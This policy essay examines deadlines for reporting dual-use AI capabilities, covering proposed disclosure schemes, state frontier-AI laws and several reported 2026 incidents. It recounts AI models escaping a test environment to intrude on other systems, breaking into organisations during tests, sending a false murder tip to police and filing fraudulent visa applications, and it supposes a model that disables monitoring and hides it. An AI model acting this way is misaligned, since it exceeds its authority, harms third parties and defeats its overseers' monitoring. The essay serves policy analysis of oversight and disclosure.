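# Deadlines for reporting dual-use AI capabilities

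## What is a report of a dual-use capability, and who sends it to whom?

AI companies, outside evaluators and government institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. A test may show that a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, or help an untrained person make progress towards a biological weapon. Specialists call such an ability a dual-use capability because it can seriously threaten security or public safety but can also serve defence, medicine or other good ends. Whoever discovers one has information that others need, such as the agency that protects the power grid, the software maker that must repair the flaws and the firm that sells synthetic DNA. A reporting deadline sets how soon the discoverer must tell them. Lawmakers have mostly written such deadlines for incidents, where something has already gone wrong. A deadline for capabilities would apply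 earlier, when a model could do harm but nobody has yet used it to do so.

Researchers usually take their definition from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Joe Biden's order on the safe development of AI. Strictly, the order defines a kind of model rather than an ability. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, general-purpose model that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Three examples follow:

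- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Two clauses around the list widen the definition. A model qualifies if someone could easily modify it to show the ability, and it qualifies even if the developer supplies it with safeguards meant to keep users from the ability. The definition therefore applies to the model without its safeguards, a version the public may never use.

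President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A partial successor, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the cyber capabilities of advanced models and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The 2023 wording no longer has legal force, but researchers still commonly use it.

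The definition is also vague. Many of the experts interviewed by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) independently complained about the vagueness of existing definitions. O'Brien and colleagues expect some companies to report too much, for fear of liability, and swamp the people reading the reports. They expect others to hold back, for fear that the law would not protect a borderline report. Even an agreed scale leaves room for dispute, since one reader may take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. This is a bigger problem for a deadline than for a voluntary scheme, because the time allowed cannot sensibly start from a discovery that two competent people would classify differently.

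### Capabilities and incidents

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, is an example of capability reporting. Anthropic says the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic official, the company briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses before any external release. The briefing covered what the model could do, whether or not anyone had used it that way. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that those briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks.

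Later in 2026, autonomous OpenAI models got onto the open internet and carried out intrusions affecting Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Tom's Guide recounts in *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. A notice of those intrusions is an incident report, because it describes events with a victim, a date and a trail of evidence.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists incidents and capabilities separately among the things developers should disclose. Incidents include near misses as well as concrete harms such as deaths, serious injuries and damage to infrastructure. For capabilities, developers should disclose evidence that a system can, for example, deceive people, help to develop weapons or make long-term plans.

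Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) argue in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that a warning about a capability may allow the authorities to prevent the worst incidents altogether. They also value incident reporting, but it starts after the event. Capabilities are much harder to recognise than incidents, however. A test result is evidence about what other people might do with the model, and some warnings will prove false.

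Incident reports and capability reports sometimes overlap. The Hugging Face intrusion was an incident, but it was also evidence of what OpenAI's models could do, so the same facts may call for both kinds of report. O'Brien and colleagues point to a similar overlap with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. A researcher who uses a jailbreak to reach a dangerous capability has found both a flaw in the safeguards and the capability itself. They suggest that companies ask people to mark which of the two they are reporting, and that whoever reads the reports be able to redirect them.

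### From finder to coordinator to defender

The scheme that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes for the United States is based on desk research and interviews with 66 people from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities. After a pilot workshop with seven of them, O'Brien and colleagues switched to individual interviews and revised the design as they received criticism. The paper reports what "many" or "several" experts thought, which is useful for finding obstacles but is much weaker evidence that the scheme would work.

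O'Brien and colleagues say their scheme is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer security practice of telling the maker of flawed software privately and publishing after an agreed or fixed period. A guide to that practice, which they quote, describes someone who finds a flaw and keeps asking "who else should I tell?" Their scheme sets out in advance whom an AI tester should tell. The comparison has to be loose because a software maker can usually repair its own product, but an AI developer that restricts its own model does not stop a rival from training another with the same ability. Much of the repair therefore has to happen elsewhere, in power stations, hospitals and DNA screening systems.

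Reporting involves three roles. The finder is whoever first identifies the capability, whether the developer's staff, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, an office (preferably inside the US government) that collects reports, sorts them by urgency (triage) and sends them to defenders, who can reduce the harm. Defenders include agencies responsible for particular risks, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and DNA synthesis companies.

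A defender's response depends on the danger. A government can test other models of similar size to learn whether the capability is widespread. A developer can limit access to the model, guard it better against theft or delay its release. DNA companies can improve their screening so that it no longer depends on a sequence resembling a known pathogen. These measures take time, and O'Brien and colleagues think they can succeed only if, in the meantime, hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot access a system that has it. The time this gives defenders is their lead time. Private reporting is meant to protect it, since someone who discovers a capability and sees no trusted channel for reporting it may publish the finding, which would alert hostile actors as well as defenders.

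Researchers disagree about whether one office should receive all reports. O'Brien and colleagues favour a central office because someone who finds a capability may not know which agency to approach, and because companies would have a single set of requirements. Kolt and colleagues think it might be better to send cybersecurity and biosecurity reports to the agencies that specialise in those fields. They would also share information about risks with outside experts, and with other developers that contribute reports themselves. If reports go to a central office first, a deadline for sending them there does not limit how long the office takes to pass them to someone who can act.

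### Four gaps

O'Brien and colleagues found that parts of this path already existed in 2024, but that it had four gaps. The first is in evaluation, because nobody can report a capability that tests miss. Several interviewees doubted that existing tests captured the risks that worried them, and a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. O'Brien and colleagues leave this gap largely unresolved and assume that methods will improve.

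The reporting gap exists because people and companies that find dual-use capabilities have reasons not to report them. Companies fear leaks, lost trade secrets and damage to their reputation. A tester who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets might face prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. When the paper appeared, employees and contractors had no whistleblower protection, and people who found a capability had no obvious office to report it to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires developers of the most advanced models to put whistleblower protections in place, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

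The "coordination gap" described in the paper was the lack of a federal body responsible for sorting capability reports and passing them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, received the reports that the 2023 order required. It was poorly placed to share them widely, and the order relied on a legal power that officials had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. The order's revocation then ended the reporting requirement. The 2026 order created a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It would not handle a finding that a model can help design a pathogen.

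The last problem is the defence gap. Agencies with long experience of biological or cyber threats can extend their work to AI, but it is less clear which existing agency should handle deception by a model or a model's ability to act on its own. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator handle these risks until a more suitable body can take over.

### The cyber scenario

The paper describes a hypothetical case where the path works. Partway through training, a company's own tests show that a model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find weaknesses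 across several sectors so that operators can patch them. A year later, a US adversary builds a similarly capable model and attacks, but achieves little.

The company's report, the coordinator's triage and CISA's check would each use up some of that year of lead time, though the scenario includes no durations for them. If the company had spent four months deciding whether its result was real, a third of the lead time would have passed before any defender heard of it. In the paper's second scenario, about a tool for designing viruses, a much broader set of actors could have a similar model within six to twelve months. Reporting also takes an extra step in that scenario, because academic researchers make the discovery and tell the company, which must then tell the coordinator.

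Events in 2026 partly resembled the first scenario. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview early to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic dealt with these defenders directly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws that such models find. If that is right, the imagined year looks less generous than it did in 2024, because repairs may take up most of it.

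### Where deadlines enter

O'Brien and colleagues say little about deadlines, although their proposal is much concerned with time. They list "a lack of specified deadlines for any parties" last among the lesser problems under the reporting gap. In a footnote, they recommend that any mandatory system include timelines for developers to report what they find. They cite two American rules on cyber incidents as precedents but don't suggest how long the timelines for AI should be. They also want companies to be open about how quickly they respond to independent researchers, so that researchers have less reason to go public. Others have since proposed specific deadlines. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would give registered outside evaluators 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk", according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

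A workable deadline rule specifies who must report, what starts the time limit, how long it lasts, who receives the report and what it must contain, and what happens if it is late. New York's rule on incidents, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is one example. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) sets out its terms, and the table lists them beside those of the 2024 proposal for capabilities.

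| Part of the deadline | New York's rule for incidents | O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the report | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers of dual-use foundation models; other finders may report voluntarily |
| Trigger | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | Open, pending agreed thresholds |
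| Time allowed | 72 hours | "Reporting timelines" of no stated length |
| Recipient and content | A state office called DIGIT, through a secure portal | A federal coordinator; test results, safeguards and computing power used, but no training techniques |
| Consequence of lateness | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | "Sanctions" of no stated kind |

New York's 72-hour deadline can start from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, not only from the developer's own determination, which makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying that determination. If an incident carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours and still file the 72-hour report with the state.

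What a report must contain also limits how quickly a company can send it. O'Brien and colleagues want a capability report to contain a full account of the dangerous-capability tests run on the model, the safeguards in place and planned, and the computing resources used to train it. A company could hardly assemble all that as quickly as it could send a warning. They also want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, which is in tension with their aim of letting companies share test results without risking regulatory liability. A rule could satisfy both aims by penalizing companies that fail to report or report falsely, while protecting them from liability for what they disclose, but its drafters would have to decide what happens to a company that reports honestly but late.

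## What is lost when no deadline applies?

In the United States, a company that discovers a dual-use capability in its own model can largely choose when to tell anyone. As CNA explained in September 2026, American law does not broadly require companies to disclose alarming new capabilities publicly before they cause concrete harm. No reporting system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour when they discover it, either.

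The argument for a deadline is that defenders need time to prepare, but the company that finds a capability decides when that time starts. Reporting early hurts that company more than anyone else, while the harm from reporting late falls mostly on other people. Without a deadline, nobody can call a report late or penalise the company that sent it.

### Why a finder may wait

AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During that time, defenders learn of a new capability only if the company, or a tester it has given access, tells them. People affected by an incident can also depend on the company to tell them about it. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations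 during security tests. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

A company that reports loses control of the news, and this can harm it within days. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to their website, and that it would publish an account that Friday. The police announced it first (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). In the same week Anthropic told the government that a model had submitted visa applications through a State Department website. White House officials replied the day the company contacted them, in a statement condemning the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". *Anthropic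 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. Both reports concerned incidents. A leaked report about a capability could do a company more harm, since it would also show rivals how far its research had got.

Without a deadline, a developer may risk losing its product. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from supplying either model to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Access returned on 30 June, after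 18 days.

Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak had prompted the order, so the company did not lose its product because it reported a capability. The episode could still discourage other developers from reporting, because Anthropic had apparently cooperated with the government's testers and alarmed officials took its newest models off the market anyway. A company planning a launch next month has an obvious reason to hold back a worrying result until it is quite sure.

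Legal risk can also discourage laboratories from reporting. Export controls restrict the sharing of information that could help someone build a weapon, and a laboratory that shares such findings may face civil penalties or criminal liability. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) concludes that this can make non-disclosure the safer course. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a related problem with incident reports. A candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. A capability report would carry a similar risk. If someone later used the model for an attack, the report would prove that the company knew what the model could do and when it knew.

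Suppose a company gets a worrying test result on a Monday. If it reports on Tuesday, it takes on all the risks of reporting at once for a result that may be a mistake. If it waits a week, it can repeat the test, consult its lawyers and keep preparing its launch. Hospitals and software makers lose that week without knowing it, so they cannot object. The next Monday, the company may have equally good reasons to wait another week. Months can pass this way without anyone acting in bad faith.

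Companies do bear some of the consequences of delay. If an attacker used the capability, customers, courts and officials would ask how long the developer had known about it. But those consequences are uncertain and come later, while the burdens of reporting are immediate. The attacker may also use a different company's model with the same ability, and nobody may ever connect the harm with the first company's silence.

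### Late by what standard?

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It did not specify a deadline in hours or days. Curi and colleagues point out that it also left unclear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

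Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. If the tip counted as a reportable incident, nine days would be too slow under New York's 72-hour rule, had it been in force, but within California's 15-day limit, according to The Paypers. Whether nine days is "immediate" depends on who is judging, and when. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police, who had no written standard either, called the whole interval since July "unacceptable".

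This vagueness hurts careful companies too, because they can never show that they reported on time. An employee who thinks a report is overdue has no date to point to when a manager asks for one more round of tests.

The administration has agreed dates for other duties. On 3 December 2026 officials met the six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones for audits, board oversight and controls, but no deadline for reporting an incident or a capability.

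### How much time a delay uses up

One rough way to measure the harm from delay is to estimate how soon others will have the same capability. Open-weight models are a useful comparison because their developers publish the trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy for good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by about four months. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

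The table shows this gap as if it began on the day of discovery. Four months is about 122 days, and seven months is about 213.

| Report sent after | Share of a four-month gap used | Lead time left | Share of a seven-month gap used | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.5% | 119 days | 1.4% | 210 days |
| 7 days | 6% | 115 days | 3% | 206 days |
| 15 days | 12% | 107 days | 7% | 198 days |
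| 91 days | 75% | 31 days | 43% | 122 days |

A company that saved its findings for a quarterly report could wait up to 91 days, which is three quarters of the shorter gap. The difference between 3 days and 15 is about a tenth of that gap.

How much a reporting delay matters depends on how long defenders need to do their work. If *L* is the gap before the capability spreads, *r* is the delay before the report and *d* is the time defenders need, they finish in time only if *r* + *d* is no greater than *L*. With a gap of 122 days and a repair that takes 90, the report can arrive as late as day 32, so a company that reports on day 15 still leaves defenders enough time. If the repair takes 110 days, the report must arrive by day 12, and day 15 is too late.

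Some repairs take longer than the whole gap before a capability spreads. If defenders need 180 days, even a report on day 3 leaves them exposed for 61 days after the capability has spread, and a report on day 91 leaves them exposed for 149. For such repairs, each day of delay in reporting adds a day of exposure. Encryption is an extreme case. In December 2026, AI companies' warnings about weaknesses in current encryption led US agencies to press for faster upgrades, which officials hope to complete by 2031, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A slow repair therefore does some of its harm before any attacker has the capability, because everything sent under the old encryption in the meantime may become readable later.

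The four-month figure is an average, and a company cannot know on the day it discovers a skill whether that skill will spread faster or slower than average. A figure for general or cyber ability may also be a poor guide to how soon an open-weight model could help design a pathogen.

If the estimate compares the release dates of models, the real gap is longer than the table assumes, because companies usually find a capability before they release the model that has it. Six weeks of internal use before release would lengthen the gap from 122 days to 164, so a 91-day delay would take up 55 per cent of it rather than 75 per cent.

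In other circumstances the gap is much shorter. Once the developer releases its own model, a user who gets past the safeguards can use the capability without waiting for an open-weight rival. Anyone who steals the weights has it at once. A report sent after a theft can still help defenders limit the damage, but it gives them no head start. Since a company cannot predict a theft and may not notice one, it cannot safely assume that it has four months to report.

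### Delays recorded in 2026

A company may give notice late because it was slow to discover what its model did or can do, or because it was slow to tell anyone afterward. A reporting deadline directly shortens only the second delay. The best-documented cases of 2026 involve Anthropic, partly because it published so many dates.

| Case | Kind | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected |
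|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Incident | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |
| A fourth break-in during tests | Incident | Six to eight months | Not public |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Incident | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications to the State Department | Incident | About four months for the first | At least 8 days |

The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, identified all three cases on Friday 24 July, and sent notices on Monday 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published its account on 30 July. It lists the firm that built the tests among those it told, but no government office. A later search found the fourth case, from January, and Anthropic says it has since told everyone affected.

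In the Philadelphia case, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police learned of it on 7 October. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have shortened this 81-day delay by six days. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", which combines the two stages. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped the police far more than faster reporting. Hoefer similarly counts "at least three different clocks" in the episode.

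A model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department processed none of the applications.

A deadline can still speed up discovery at other companies. Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Within three days, Anthropic had found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had waited another month, Anthropic would probably have started looking later, and the affected organisations would have heard later. OpenAI had little reason of its own to consider this benefit when deciding how quickly to publish.

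All four cases in the table are incidents, and capabilities may well be different. With millions of test records, a company can easily overlook something a model did on one night in July. But it usually discovers a dangerous capability by testing for it, so it knows the date of the result. It can still discover the capability late if it tests late or uses weak tests. Once it has a clear result, though, any further delay is a delay in reporting, which a deadline could prevent.

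The capability cases of 2026 lack the dates needed to test this. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Nextgov reported that senior officials heard about its abilities before any external release, but that could have been in the first of those weeks or the last. The date Anthropic first recognised how good the model was at finding software flaws would matter just as much. If the company knew from the first day and told officials only at the end, at least 42 days passed, a third of a four-month gap. Even a strict deadline would have changed little if Anthropic told them within a week of a clear result.

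The encryption warnings have the same problem, because the public does not know when AI companies made the underlying discoveries or how long they took to tell the government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. These disclosures resemble capability reports, since they warned of what advanced AI might make possible and described no attack. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times) reports that a US official declined to name the companies and that exactly what they found remains unclear.

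There is good evidence that incidents can go undiscovered for months, and some evidence that companies then take a week or more to report them. The claim that companies withhold knowledge of dangerous capabilities is based on their incentives, since there is not yet a documented case with dates. A deadline would at least produce the missing evidence, because a company would have to record when it discovered the capability to prove that it reported on time.

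### The case for relying on trust

Opponents of a fixed deadline can cite the same events. Anthropic had no general federal duty to look for old break-ins or to publish what it found. But it notified the organisations concerned within three days of discovery, over a weekend, as fast as New York's rule will require for incidents.

The encryption disclosures are an even better example, because the danger had not yet caused any known harm. Companies told the government privately, and the government told the people who could act. The NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption, and said in a joint statement with the other agencies that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. WPXI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies then backed the call for upgrades. The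 chief executive of Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, said he had received a briefing whose details he could not yet share. The information appears to have passed from finder to coordinator to defender as intended, and hostile actors learned little about the discoveries themselves.

Companies might also write better reports when they trust the government than when they are compelled to report. A company forced to file within days, under threat of a fine, might send only the minimum that its lawyers thought safe. It can test whether its model answers difficult questions about pathogens, but it may not know which answers a weapons programme still lacks. Intelligence agencies may know that, but they cannot put it on a public form. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, therefore proposes a standing centre where cleared staff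 from companies and government would exchange classified threat information and findings about what models can do, which would give companies something useful in return for their reports. She would bar officials from using the shared information to punish companies, and would protect those that take part in good faith from some legal liability.

Rushing a disclosure can cause errors even when no deadline requires it. In July Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' values. It later withdrew that judgement after finding that the models had reasoned selectively and acted recklessly. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis. The same wish led it to use a faster search, which missed the records containing the fourth case. The affected organisations were still better off with a partly mistaken warning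 in July than with a complete one in September. Anthropic also corrected itself in public, which a company facing penalties for inaccurate reports might hesitate to do.

These arguments are serious, but they rely on an unusual set of cases. Most of the dates come from one company's own accounts, and that company was under close public scrutiny. The record also includes only findings that someone chose to disclose, so the promptness of those reports is weak evidence of how many dangerous capabilities were found and never reported.

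Relying on trust also requires the government to maintain companies' trust. Hersman herself writes that trust between the government and AI companies has been low since the June order, which she calls seemingly punitive and arbitrary. It may have fallen further in October, when Anthropic reported the visa applications itself and received a public rebuke the same day. The protections Hersman proposes would address the fear of such treatment. They could operate alongside a deadline, because they govern what officials may do with a report, not when a company must send it.

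## Which deadlines already bind AI developers?

Developers of the most advanced AI models already face legal reporting deadlines in California and the European Union, and will face them in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. The shortest deadline is 24 hours, but the short deadlines apply almost entirely to incidents. A company that discovers a capability through testing usually doesn't have to report it until it releases the model or sends its next quarterly summary to a state office.

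### Three state laws

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law does not define "discovering".

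New York's RAISE Act reuses much of California's wording but allows less time. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine or reasonably believe that it occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert that describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer under the text, although Infobae's account limits it to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The text uses that revenue threshold to determine which developers the state can fine and which must also publish a safety framework and send risk summaries.

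Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours, counted only from the reasonable belief. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing to 6 July 2026 and describes the law as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. New York and Illinois both keep California's 24-hour reporting deadline for imminent danger.

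These limits are realistic because the reports are short. A developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a brief, plain statement of what happened, and may amend the report when it learns more. Someone could write that in an afternoon, while the full capability report that O'Brien and colleagues wanted would take far longer.

The computing threshold excludes some dangerous models. All three laws would probably not cover a specialised tool for designing viruses, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario, because it isn't general-purpose and is unlikely to need 10²⁶ operations.

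### What counts as an incident

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

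A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

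A company's tests might show that its model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. If nobody has stolen the weights, the company still controls the model, and nobody has been harmed, the finding fits none of the four parts of the definition, so the company does not owe an incident report in 15 days or in 72 hours. The 24-hour duty does not apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents that also pose an imminent danger.

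The theft of a dangerous model may also go unreported. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the model in this example, the theft would become a critical safety incident under the first part only once it caused a death or injury. Defenders most need a warning before then, because the thief already has the capability.

On the facts made public, most of the 2026 cases probably also fall outside the definition. The break-ins at three organisations, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications caused no known death or injury, and nothing near $1 billion in damage. The false tip deceived the police, but the law covers deception of the developer. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. For it to qualify, an attorney general would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI in order to escape and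 that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the closest the state laws come to a short deadline for reporting a capability, because it can apply even if no one has been harmed. Suppose a company is testing how well a model can hack, and the model disables the monitoring software and conceals this. The company did not design the test to elicit deception, so the exclusion for tests arguably does not apply, and the 15-day or 72-hour limit could start. If the company had designed the test to find out whether the model would deceive its overseers, the same behaviour would not be reportable. The exclusion spares safety teams from having to report their ordinary work, which routinely involves provoking bad behaviour. But it also means that a company can find a dangerous capability by testing for it and have no duty to report it quickly.

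Legislators apparently hoped for more from incident reports. The California Legislature's opening findings in SB 53 describe timely reporting as a way for government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening capabilities emerge. New York's findings contain the same sentence without the words about assessing and responding. A definition of an incident that mostly requires injury is poorly suited to either aim, because officials may learn of the capability only after somebody has used it.

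### How capability findings reach the states

The state laws do cover capabilities, but in other documents. A large frontier developer (one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The Illinois requirements to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor each year start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

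These duties largely follow what companies were already doing. A system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the release-time duty if it contains the required summaries. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies were already describing capabilities at release, but they had no similar practice of telling a government within days of a test result that lawmakers could copy.

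A report published at a model's release gives defenders little time to prepare, because it may appear on the day users gain access. Hostile actors can read it too. A company may redact passages to protect public safety or national security, and the case for redaction is stronger for more dangerous findings. The company must describe the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. None of the three laws requires it to send the redacted passage to an official when it publishes the report.

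The laws treat a model as deployed when the company makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. In Project Glasswing, a limited release, partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. This looks like use rather than evaluation, so a similar release would probably require a published report even if the public had no access.

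For models still inside a company, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer sets that other schedule and informs the state in writing, while in New York the state office must agree to it. Illinois's text also mentions the agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether this applies to the schedule or only to later updates.

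The words "internal use" may exclude the findings that defenders most need. A model that might sabotage its own developer's research clearly poses a risk through internal use, but one that could help a stranger make a nerve agent poses little risk while only trusted staff can use it. A company could reasonably conclude that the nerve agent finding concerns a future release and leave it out of the summary. If it then decided never to release the model, it would not have to publish a release-time report either, although a rival might soon train a model with the same ability.

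Suppose a company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. On 6 April its tests clearly show that a new model can plan and carry out attacks on water systems. If the company counts this as a risk of internal use, the summary reaches the state on 30 June, 85 days later. That is 70 per cent of the four-month gap before open-weight models are likely to catch up. If the company releases the model on 18 May, the public report is due by that date, 42 days after the result. If the company had instead discovered a critical safety incident on 6 April, it would have had to tell New York and Illinois by 9 April, under the 72-hour rules, and California by 21 April.

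The delay could be longer, because the company must provide a summary of an assessment, and a test result is only one part of that. If its staff are still repeating tests on 30 June, the company can argue that it has nothing to summarise until 30 September. By then 177 days would have passed, which is longer than the four-month gap.

Even a prompt summary may not reach anyone who can act on it. The California and Illinois laws list incident reports, but not internal-use summaries, among the documents officials may forward to the federal government and state agencies. Both states also restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. New York lets its office send both kinds of document to other governmental bodies. None of the three laws provides a way to share either document with private defenders, such as software makers and DNA synthesis firms.

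A company that keeps a finding to itself between these reports is still barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. It could not safely tell a journalist that tests had found nothing, but it may decline to answer. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for assessing or managing such risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no one has been harmed yet. A worried tester in California can therefore warn the attorney general on the day of the result, but the law does not require the tester to do so. If the tester uses the company's internal channel instead, the company's directors may not see the warning for up to three months.

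New York could require more reporting without a new statute, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. The law's examples include information after an incident and plans for sharing information, but the list is open-ended. The office could try to require a brief notice when a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer might object that the legislature had already chosen quarterly and release-time reports for such findings.

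California's built-in review is less promising. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Europe's two-week notice

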